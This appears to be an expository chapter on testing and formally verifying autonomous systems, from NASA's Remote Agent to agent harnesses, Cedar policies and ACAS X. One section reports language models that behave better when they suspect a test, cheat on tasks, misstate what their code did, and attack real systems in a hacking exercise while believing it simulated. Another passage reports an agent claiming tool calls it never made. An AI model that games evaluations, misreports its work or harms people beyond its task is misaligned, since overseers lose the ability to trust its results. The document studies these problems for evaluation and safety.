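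The team had too little time left to test variations of the new scenario as thoroughly as those of the old one, so it concentrated on when the Remote Agent might request a new plan after a failure. Two days contain 172,800 possible starting times, one for each second, but the structure of the plan changes only at certain moments, such as when there is no longer time for some activity. The team identified 25 such moments by hand and ran 88 tests at, near and between them.

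These tests revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of starting times, or roughly 14 minutes out of the two days. The team prepared procedures for that case. If they had chosen 88 starting times at random, they would have had only about a 36% chance of finding any of these failures.

By then, fixing a bug had become risky too, because any change to the software could invalidate earlier test results and there was no time to repeat all the tests. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to leave a known bug in place and restrict the goals to avoid triggering it.

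The planner showed no fault in flight, although a deadlock in the software that carried out its plans interrupted the experiment. While working on the first plan, the planner unexpectedly searched in a different order than it had on the ground, because the spacecraft had a different file of asteroid targets. It still produced a correct plan. Nayak and colleagues reasonably see this as evidence that the planner could cope with last-minute changes, but it also shows that the final ground tests had used the wrong input.

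### How much a clean record proves

The planner made only a handful of plans in flight. A planner that failed half the time would still succeed on four plans in a row about 6% of the time, so the flight alone is weak evidence that the planner was reliable. Smith and colleagues admit that they had no objective measure of its reliability even after all their tests.

Statistics can provide such a measure under certain conditions. Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability *p*. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

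(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure. It is about 0.3% for the 960 sliding puzzles that each of the best language models solved without a mistake.

The bound applies only if the trials are a random sample of the situations people will use the system in. Tests meant to find bugs are deliberately unusual, so they don't meet this condition. An all-pairs test set may be much better at exposing bugs than 300 ordinary tasks, but you can't convert its results into a failure rate.

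Testing takes impractically long for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a standard of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for the probability of failure during a mission of one to ten hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system fails at most once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at the same time would still take 34 years.

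As programmers remove a program's bugs, the remaining ones show up more and more rarely, so they take longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs reduced one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

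Another idea is to write several versions of a program and let them vote. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that failures are independent at very low rates would take as much testing as the voting was meant to save.

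Not every system is this hard to test. Butler and Finelli consider programs that process ten or more inputs per second, such as flight controls. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the same requirement falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is feasible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

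Testing can establish modest levels of reliability for many language-model agents, since people can run thousands of trial tasks in parallel. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. That may be good enough for an assistant whose mistakes are easy to undo. But if the same agent handles a million tasks a day, the test results are consistent with 1,000 failures every day.

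### Testing a language-model agent

A separate judge works just as well for a language-model agent as for a planner, if it examines what the agent did rather than what the agent says it did. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes reviewing solutions by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations at first made the grader seem wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, and that the difference mattered.

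All-pairs testing can also be used on learned agents. Testers of a refund agent might vary the payment method, the age of the order, the customer's language and whether a database call fails. Ten such parameters with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 tests can cover every pair of values from different parameters.

One run per test is usually not enough for a language-model agent, because the model's output tends to vary from run to run. The Remote Agent's planner also made some random choices, but the testers controlled them by setting the starting number of its random-number generator. If an agent fails a particular test 10% of the time, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

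It is much harder to tell whether the tests have covered everything important. Smith and colleagues had no good measure of coverage for their planner either, but they suggested some possibilities, such as counting how many of the domain model's constraints the tests had used, or finding goals that compete for the same resource and testing those together. These measures depend on having a written model, and a language model's weights contain no list of constraints to count. Testers can count the tools, policy rules and database states that their tests involve, but this measures coverage of the agent's surroundings, not of the network that makes the decisions.

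The team's 88 tests of starting times relied on the same kind of knowledge. The team could skip almost all of the 172,800 possible times because they could tell from the domain model where the plan's structure would change. Testers have no comparable way to tell which differences between two prompts will change an agent's behavior. For example, replacing meaningful names with random strings only slightly lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning score, but Corrêa and colleagues had to run the tests to find that out.

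Each new version of a model also needs new evidence. If programmers change one precondition in a planner's domain model, they can work out which plans use it and repeat those tests first. They can't pick out the affected tests this way after retraining a network, so 3,000 tasks without a failure on the old version don't support the same bound for the new one. Repeating the tests takes less work than it did in 1999 if a program can judge the results.

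Developers also use versions that the public never sees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Some of the most severe risks may come from earlier versions already in use inside the company.

### Agents that suspect a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. This was a safe assumption for the Remote Agent's planner, which ran the same search whenever it received the same input. A language model may behave differently in a test because its input can contain signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company name or an unusually convenient opportunity to cheat.

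Recent models often detect such signs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of these tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

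*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes "evaluation awareness", the ability to recognize a test, from "evaluation invariance", behaving the same way whether or not the model suspects a test. If a model were perfectly invariant, its test results would be just as useful even if it suspected a test every time.

Some evidence suggests that current models fall short of this. Anthropic had an investigator use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to examine transcripts of its automated behavior tests. In 43% of them, a judge concluded that Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the model's behavior changed, or by how much.

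The experiment by peralice measured how often models cheated on a task with an obvious opportunity to do so, with and without a line at the top of the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. Testing Fable 5.2 only with the line would have underestimated its cheating rate on this task by a factor of almost five. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

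More trials would not correct an error like this. The 3/*n* bound shrinks as *n* grows, but it applies only to situations like the ones in the sample. If a model recognizes all of its 3,000 trials as tests, the 0.1% bound covers only its behavior when it recognizes a test. The Remote Agent's testers made a similar mistake when they tried only turns of up to 20 minutes. They could have corrected it by adding longer turns, but it is hard to remove every sign of a test when nobody knows which signs the model can detect.

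An agent can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, without valid justification, that the people it was attacking were part of the test.

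Järviniemi and colleagues found evidence that such a model can behave badly even when it believes the people are real. The model often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems right, since the original incident showed that a model can be wrong about what is simulated.

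Good behavior in a test is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models noticing that they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Testers can investigate this with Smith and colleagues' one-change method. They run the same task with and without a particular sign of a test and compare the failure rates, as peralice did with the added line. If the rates differ, the original test results don't reliably show how the model behaves in real use. If the rates are the same, the model may still be reacting to another sign that appears in both versions. Records of real use don't have this problem, but they are available only after the agent has started work.

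## Verifying the software that carries out the plan

The Remote Agent's planner worked in flight, but the experiment still halted within a day. The fault was in the executive, the program that took each finished plan and sent the commands to the spacecraft. The executive ran many tasks at once, and the order in which they happened to run could make it fail even when the plan was correct. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive two years earlier, as they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

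### Five errors in 1997

Two tasks in the executive could have conflicting goals, such as turning the camera on and turning it off. Each task therefore had to lock a property, such as "camera on", in a shared table before trying to make it true. A database recorded the spacecraft's actual state. If a locked property stopped being true, a background program called the daemon was supposed to detect the mismatch and handle the tasks that relied on that property.

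In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues analyzed this part of the executive with the model checker Spin. Spin doesn't accept Lisp, the executive's programming language, so they translated the code by hand and left out whatever didn't affect the lock table. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model with only a few tasks and properties. The modeling took about 12 person-weeks. Each Spin run searched up to 200,000 states in at most about 20 seconds.

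They checked two requirements:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked property fails, every task that relies on it eventually stops.

They found five errors this way. One broke the first requirement. The daemon could interrupt a task just as the task was releasing a lock, and the lock then stayed in place forever. The programmers had protected all the other code against such interruptions, but not the release. Three other errors broke the second requirement, and the fifth only made some code run twice.

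All five errors that Havelund and colleagues found using their simplified model were real. But they never proved that the model kept every error in the original Lisp code, so the code could have contained others.

### A signal at the wrong moment

One of the errors was in how the daemon went to sleep. When it had nothing to do, it slept until it received a signal that the table or the database had changed. A signal that arrived while the daemon was still working would have had no effect, so the programmers gave each kind of event a counter that went up with every signal. Before going to sleep, the daemon compared the counters with the total it had stored. If there had been a new event, it checked the table again.

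This protection has a small gap. A property can fail after the daemon compares the counters and finds nothing new, but before it goes to sleep. The counter goes up, but the daemon doesn't check it again, so it goes to sleep without detecting the failure. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the comparison and the start of the sleep into a critical section, a piece of code that other tasks can't interrupt.

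Testing is a poor way to find such a gap, because testers don't control the order in which tasks take their steps. Two tasks with ten steps each can interleave in

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

ways, and each test run tries only one of them. Spin covers all of them, and it can do so quickly because many different orders lead to the same states.

### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on May 17, 1999. By 7:00 the next morning it had achieved 70% of its objectives, but the team noticed that it had failed to carry out a command. The agent's executive was stuck, and the spacecraft was 96 million kilometers from Earth (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*, 2001).

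Two of its tasks depended on signals from each other. The first had the same gap as the daemon:

| Order | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the counter and finds no new signal | |
| 2 | | Sends its signal, and the counter goes up |
| 3 | | Waits for a signal from the first task |
| 4 | Goes to sleep, waiting for the signal it has just missed | |

Each task was now waiting for the other, which is called a deadlock. The imaginary rover could get stuck in a similar way between steps 4 and 5 of its plan. The driving program checks whether the arm has reported that it is stowed, the report arrives a moment later, and the program then goes to sleep waiting for a report that has already arrived. A plan validator would not detect this problem because the plan itself is valid.

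The rest of the spacecraft was healthy, and the executive still responded to low-level commands. The team used these to collect information, then stopped the experiment. By late Tuesday afternoon they had found the cause. On Friday they ran a new six-hour scenario, which achieved the remaining 30% of the objectives. They had also written a patch, but the mission decided not to send it, because nobody had tested it enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again.

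The deadlock had never occurred in more than 300 hours of testing the whole system on the ground. By the 3/*n* rule, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1% per hour. At 1% per hour, the chance of a failure in 20 hours of flight would be 18%. Even this bound holds only if the tests resembled the flight, and the deadlock occurred under conditions the testers had not anticipated.

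Havelund's group then tried to find the error without being told where it was. On Friday afternoon one team began reading the executive's code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The other team built a model from these lines, and by Sunday morning Spin had found the deadlock. The experiment shows that Spin can quickly confirm a suspicion. It is weaker evidence that Spin would have found the error unaided, because members of both teams had recognized the pattern from 1997.

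The 1997 analysis could not have prevented the deadlock, because the faulty code didn't exist yet. The group's task was also to evaluate the method, not to approve the executive, and it lacked the resources to model the rest of the code. A model-checking result applies only to the parts of the code that were modeled, and only to that version.

### The harness as an executive

In a language-model agent, the harness does the executive's job. It queues tool calls, holds the agent's permissions and starts subagents to handle parts of the task. The harness is ordinary software, so the methods for verifying an executive carry over almost completely. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for such software, lists properties that engineers could check, such as that no action happens without authorization and that an agent can't give a subagent more permissions than it has itself.

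Nobody can describe exactly what the network will output, but a proof about the harness can allow for any output. A model checker then tries every kind of reply that the harness treats differently, just as Spin tried every order of events. If a requirement holds in all these cases, it holds for any network, including a retrained or manipulated one.

Real harnesses often fail on replies that their programmers didn't expect. For *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) read 3,037 bug reports about four popular open-source agent projects, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI. They identified 255 bugs that appear only when the language model responds in a particular way and the harness handles the response badly. In one, a Codex subagent received a copy of its parent's history, ignored the instruction to do its own task, and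 started more subagents as if it were the parent.

A harness can prevent this kind of runaway whatever the network does. Suppose it limits each agent to three subagents and 50 tool calls, and allows only two levels of subagents. Then the run can have at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents and make at most 13 × 50 = 650 calls. *Bounded Loops* (2026) develops proofs of this kind, which show before a run starts that it will end and how many resources it can use.

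Other bugs are harder to state as a violated requirement. In 108 of the 255 cases, the result was wrong but no error message appeared. For example, Codex summarized a long session and left out the files that the agent had already edited. The agent then made a new plan as if it had just started. To prove that this can't happen, engineers would first have to specify what a summary must contain.

### Agents that work at the same time

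Subagents that run in parallel can interfere with each other, much as the executive's tasks did. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a coding task in which one subagent created a test file and another overwrote it with a different one, so the first carried on with the wrong file. In another case, a subagent replaced the system's copy of Git, and later checks used the altered version. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a bug report in which several agents ran in parallel and some of their contributions were missing from the final result.

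The outcome can be wrong even if every agent does its own task correctly. In an example from *CoAgent* (2026), three services on a computer cluster are running the wrong software version. Agent A has to find and repair every affected service. Agent B has to make a trial copy of one of these services, geo, using whatever version geo is running.

1. A lists the three faulty services.
2. B reads geo's version, which is still the wrong one.
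3. A repairs the three services.
4. B creates the copy with the wrong version.

If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version. If B had gone first, A would have found the faulty copy and repaired it too. Database engineers call a run serializable if doing the tasks one after another, in some order, could have produced the same result. This run is not serializable. A harness could prevent such a run by making B check geo's version again before creating the copy, with no other agent able to act between the check and the copy.

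In the Remote Agent, there was very little time between checking a value and acting on it, so the value had little chance to change. A language model may reason for minutes between the two steps, which leaves far more time for a change. Errors of this kind that were rare in conventional software may therefore be common in teams of agents.

A harness also depends on services that it doesn't control. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) explains that the harness may be unable to determine whether an action took effect after a crash, a timeout or a lost reply. If a refund request times out, sending it again may pay the customer twice, while assuming that it worked may leave the customer unpaid. A proof about the harness can't establish whether the refund went through, because that record is in the bank's computer. The bank has to help, for example by accepting a unique number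 with each refund and ignoring requests that repeat a number.

Agents often handle such situations badly. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined recorded runs in which an action had demonstrably only partly taken effect. When the agent continued after such an action, it left the task's rules violated about a quarter of the time.

### Model checking for teams of agents

*TraceFix* (2026) applies the approach of the 1997 analysis to teams of language-model agents, using TLC, a model checker for the specification language TLA+. In one task, seven agents write a long survey paper together, sharing six locks and 17 message channels. TLC found a deadlock in which a central agent could finish before another agent had completed its revisions, leaving three more agents stuck. After two rounds of repair, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

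This result assumes that the agents follow the protocol. The harness enforces part of it by rejecting messages on undeclared channels and making agents wait for a lock. But the order of the steps appears only in each agent's prompt, and a language model can fail to follow its prompt. In 8.8% of runs, agents caused problems by taking steps out of order. *TraceFix* suggests having the harness track each agent's current step as well.

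Language models have made the modeling itself much less work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the company's software kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the order of events).

Tolmach and Klaus warn that such a model may not match the code. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the appendix of the paper that introduced the underlying algorithm. The specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Specifications from frontier models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real program.

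A poor model can still help find bugs, because a programmer can check each reported error against the code. *AgentRFC* (2026) automates this step for the protocols that agents use to communicate, by replaying TLC's counterexamples on the running software. When the model checker finds nothing, there is no such easy way to tell whether the code is correct or the model left out the part with the bug.

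### Permissions with proofs

The part of a harness that decides what an agent may do can be small enough to prove correct. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, is for writing such permissions. A program sends Cedar a request that states who wants to do what to which object, and Cedar compares it with a set of policies that each permit or forbid something. The decision follows one rule:

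request allowed ⇔ at least one permit policy applies ∧ no forbid policy applies

Suppose one policy permits an agent to issue refunds and another forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. Cedar denies a refund on a six-month-old order, no matter how many other policies permit it.

In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved that it behaves this way. They also proved that the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision and that Cedar always reaches one.

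The hardest proof was about errors in the policies. If a policy refers to an order's "pwner" instead of its "owner", Cedar can't evaluate the policy and ignores it. If that policy is a forbid policy, Cedar may then allow what the policy was meant to prevent. Cedar therefore has a program that checks policies in advance against a description of the data. Disselkoen and colleagues proved that an accepted policy never causes such an error, as long as the requests also fit the description. Work on the proofs revealed four bugs in the checking program, one of which could make it run forever.

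Applications use a separate version of Cedar written in Rust, which the proofs don't cover. It has about 15,700 lines, compared with 1,700 for the Lean model. No proof shows that the two versions agree, so the developers run both on millions of random inputs every day and compare the answers. This and other random testing exposed 21 more bugs, some in parts with no Lean model. The developers preferred Rust because more programmers know it and it has more libraries, although the Lean model was faster in these tests, taking a median of 6 microseconds per decision against 10 for the Rust version.

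According to *Cedar* (2024), a program can also compare two sets of policies exactly by searching for a request that only one set allows. This check would be useful whenever a language model rewrites the policies, since it would reveal any permission the new version adds.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proving properties of production code used to take an enormous amount of work. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

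Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) describes a project that started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. Claude had to prove that 239 of these programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Along the way it patched bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. Smith reports 180 million lines of proofs, which the theorem prover Rocq checked.

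These proofs establish much less about each library than the seL4 proof does about its kernel, which it shows does exactly what its specification says. They mostly rule out crashes, so a library that calculates the wrong answer could still pass. They also treat each program as single-threaded, doing only one thing at a time. A deadlock like the Remote Agent's needs at least two tasks, so proofs of this kind could not rule it out in a harness.

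Proving stronger properties is also becoming feasible. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved key security properties of the encryption library behind the messaging app Signal, down to its unmodified machine code. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor.

The proof checker catches any invalid step in the 6.5 million lines, which is why Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. But people have to trust the other 26,000 lines, which is about three times the length of seL4's C code. An error there could make a proof worthless, and the checker would not detect it.

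### Permitted but unwise

A verified harness could guarantee that an agent never issues a refund above its limit, but not that a particular refund is deserved.

Some bad behavior is still easy to catch from the harness's records. In one of the Codex cases that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent claimed to have started an application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. The harness had logged no such calls, so a program could have rejected the claim by checking it against the log. If the agent had made the calls and misread the results, the log would have looked normal.

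Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. An agent allowed to read customer files and send email can email a file to the wrong person without violating either permission. Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so it could prevent this only if the harness passed it a record of what the agent had already read and someone had written a policy for that case.

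## Proving which advisories are safe in aircraft collision avoidance

Cedar's policies determine whether an agent may take an action. In aircraft collision avoidance, an action that prevents a collision at one distance can come too late at another, so engineers need to know exactly which situations each action is safe in. Researchers identified these situations for ACAS X, whose decisions come from a table too large for anyone to read.

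ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large passenger aircraft carry today. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leads its development. When another aircraft comes too close, both systems advise the pilot to climb, descend or keep the vertical speed within a limit, but never to turn. After a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, US accident investigators recommended for the first time that the FAA make ACAS X mandatory, according to The Air Current. AIN (2026) also lists a recommendation to require a helicopter version in the airspace around the busiest airports once its standard is published.

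### A table that nobody wrote by hand

TCAS follows many hand-written rules, which assume that pilots respond in a standard way. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, it told one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's instructions to descend instead. The rules did not allow TCAS to reverse its advice to the other crew, and the two aircraft collided.

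*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how ACAS X replaces such rules with a calculation. The calculation starts from a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to several possible next states with known probabilities. A state describes the positions and speeds of both aircraft, and the actions are the advisories. A near collision carries a very large penalty. Issuing an advisory carries a small one, because needless alerts distract pilots and lead them to ignore the system.

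Dynamic programming then finds the cheapest action in every state. It works backward from the moment when the aircraft would meet, so that the costs of all later states are already known. The expected cost *J* of a state *s* is

*J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*c*(*a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s*′)]

where *c*(*a*) is the cost of the action itself and the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. Suppose a collision costs 1,000 and an advisory costs 1. If the risk of collision is 2% without an advisory and 0.5% with a climb, the expected costs are 20 and 1 + 5 = 6, so climbing is better. If the risks are 0.05% and 0.01%, the costs are 0.5 and 1.1, and it is better to stay silent. The best policy in this sense therefore includes some avoidable risk.

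The calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X looks up the scores for its current situation once per second and issues the advisory with the best score. When the situation falls between the table's grid points, it interpolates. In simulations, ACAS X had a 47% lower risk of collision than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts.

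The table falls between a planner's output and a learned policy. Like a planner's output, it comes from an explicit model of what each action does. But nobody chose the individual entries, and some of them surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, it can be best to wait a little before issuing an advisory, to see which ends up higher. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing center, describes the system as machine learning.

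### When a climb comes early enough

No table can prevent every collision, because two aircraft may already be too close to avoid each other. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, therefore asked in which situations each advisory is safe. Their method has three steps:

1. Derive a safe region for each advisory, meaning the set of situations in which following it cannot lead to a near mid-air collision.
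2. Prove in a theorem prover that the region has this property.
3. Compare the regions with the advisories in the table.

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This defines a puck-shaped region around one aircraft that the other, called the intruder, must not enter.

Take an aircraft in level flight with an intruder coming straight at it at the same altitude. ACAS X advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upward at no less than a quarter of gravity, or about 8.04 feet per second squared. If the pilot reacts immediately, the slowest climb that complies goes like this:

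- Reaching 25 feet per second takes 25 / 8.04 ≈ 3.11 seconds, during which the aircraft gains 25² / (2 × 8.04) ≈ 38.9 feet.
- The remaining 61.1 feet take 61.1 / 25 ≈ 2.44 seconds.

The aircraft therefore needs about 5.55 seconds to gain 100 feet. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, the intruder covers about 4,440 feet in that time, and it must still be 500 feet away at the end. So the advisory is safe if it comes when the intruder is more than about 4,940 feet away.

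Calculating the slowest climb is enough because every other way of following the advisory takes the aircraft higher. Being higher only helps against an intruder that passes underneath. If the intruder starts 200 feet higher, the aircraft has to gain 300 feet to pass over it, and the required distance grows to about 11,340 feet. An advisory to descend, which has its own safe region, would work at a much shorter distance.

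Pilots don't react immediately, of course. ACAS X's specification allows five seconds for most advisories, and during the delay the model lets the pilot do almost anything, including accelerating downward at a third of gravity. Even a three-second delay makes a large difference in the example:

| What the pilot does at first | Time to gain 100 feet | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs immediately | 5.6 seconds | 4,940 feet |
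| Flies level for 3 seconds | 8.6 seconds | 7,340 feet |
| Accelerates downward for 3 seconds | 17.1 seconds | 14,150 feet |

In the last row, the aircraft is sinking at 32 feet per second when the pilot begins to comply. It loses about 74 feet before it reaches the advised climb rate, and must also regain that height.

Staying silent also needs a safe region. ACAS X can issue a new advisory every second, so silence is safe if some advisory would still be safe one second later, whatever the pilot does in the meantime.

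### A proof about motion

The calculation for one head-on encounter has to become a theorem about all of them. Let *r* be the horizontal distance to the intruder, *h* its height relative to the aircraft, *v* the closing speed and *H*(*t*) the height gained after *t* seconds of the slowest climb. The safe region for a climb consists of all situations in which, for every time *t* ≥ 0,

|*r* − *vt*| > 500 or *h* < *H*(*t*) − 100

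In words, at every moment the intruder is either far enough away horizontally or far enough below.

Jeannin and colleagues modeled the encounter as a program that repeats three steps any number of times. First, ACAS X keeps its current advisory or switches to any other whose safe region contains the current situation. The pilot then chooses any vertical acceleration that complies with the advisory. Finally, both aircraft move according to their equations of motion for any length of time. They proved that no run of this program leads to a near mid-air collision, using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

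Like the proof about the SAT-based planner, this one needs a statement that remains true after every step, namely that the situation lies in the safe region of the current advisory. The condition for that region covers *t* = 0, so the intruder is outside the puck now. As long as the pilot complies, the aircraft stays at or above the slowest climb, so the condition also holds a moment later. If ACAS X changes its advisory, the new one must meet its own condition at that time.

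The proof leaves quantities such as the puck's size, the closing speed and the pilot's acceleration as symbols, so it holds for any reasonable values. Another proof reduces encounters at an angle to head-on ones with a narrower puck.

A condition about every future moment is convenient for a proof, but too slow to check billions of times. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out by hand a set of ordinary inequalities that describe the same region, and proved in KeYmaera that the two versions are equivalent. For the intruder at the same altitude, the relevant inequality is

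25 × (*r* − 500) / 800 − 38.9 > 100

The left side is the height the aircraft has gained when the intruder comes within 500 feet. Solving for *r* gives 4,940 feet again. A computer can test an advisory with a little arithmetic, without simulating any flight.

### 648 billion comparisons

The table's grid has 101 horizontal distances, 45 differences in altitude, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 187 closing speeds, 37 angles and 33 possibilities for the previous advisory and whether the pilot is following it, for a total of 648,591,384,375 points. At each point, the program looked up the advisory and checked whether the situation was in that advisory's safe region. If it was not, the program looked for another advisory that would have been safe, and counted the point as a counterexample if it found one.

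With a three-second pilot delay, 97.7% of the points either were safe or had no available advisory that was provably safe. The other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion points, were counterexamples. When the pilot reacted immediately, 2.4% of the points were counterexamples.

The 2.3% figure is not the probability of bad advice, because the grid is finer where the aircraft are close together and counts common and extremely rare situations equally. The percentage also depends heavily on which points are checked. In a later comparison in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) applied this kind of check only to the roughly 196 billion points where no advisory was yet in force. They again found about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8% of those points.

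Checking every grid point leaves the situations between them unchecked. Suppose the scores for climbing, leveling off and descending are 10, 6 and 0 at one grid point, and 0, 6 and 10 at the next. Halfway between them, interpolation gives 5, 6 and 5, so ACAS X advises leveling off, which is not the highest-scoring choice at either grid point. If leveling off is unsafe there, a check of the grid points will miss it. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table but not a verification, even though the safe regions also apply between grid points.

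### A climb interrupted

One counterexample begins with the aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and the intruder descending at the same rate. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, with a closing speed of 180 feet per second. If neither pilot changes anything, the aircraft pass each other after about 22 seconds, with the climbing aircraft roughly 1,000 feet above the other.

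The table's advice in this situation is "Do Not Climb". If the pilot obeys immediately, the aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet. The intruder keeps descending, and the two nearly collide, passing only 67 feet apart vertically. Without the advisory, they would have missed each other by a wide margin.

The researchers inspected the table and found that a major cause of the failures was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally. The developers, who had independently found a similar case through simulation, began to improve the part of ACAS X that makes this estimate. Simulation finds such cases by trying encounters, while the comparison listed every grid point where the advisory failed its condition and a provably safe one existed.

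### Why many counterexamples are false alarms

The safe regions rest on the assumptions that both aircraft fly straight, the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed, ACAS X has exact values for all positions and speeds, and the pilot follows the advisory. The comparison also uses only the table, whereas the full system adjusts the scores in flight, for example near the ground or when both aircraft carry collision-avoidance equipment. If one of these assumptions fails, an advisory that passed the check may still be unsafe.

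An advisory that failed the check may also be harmless, because the conditions guarantee safety but aren't always necessary for it. The check requires an advisory to be safe even if ACAS X never changes it, but in practice the system often starts with mild advice or none, and gives a stronger advisory later if the danger remains.

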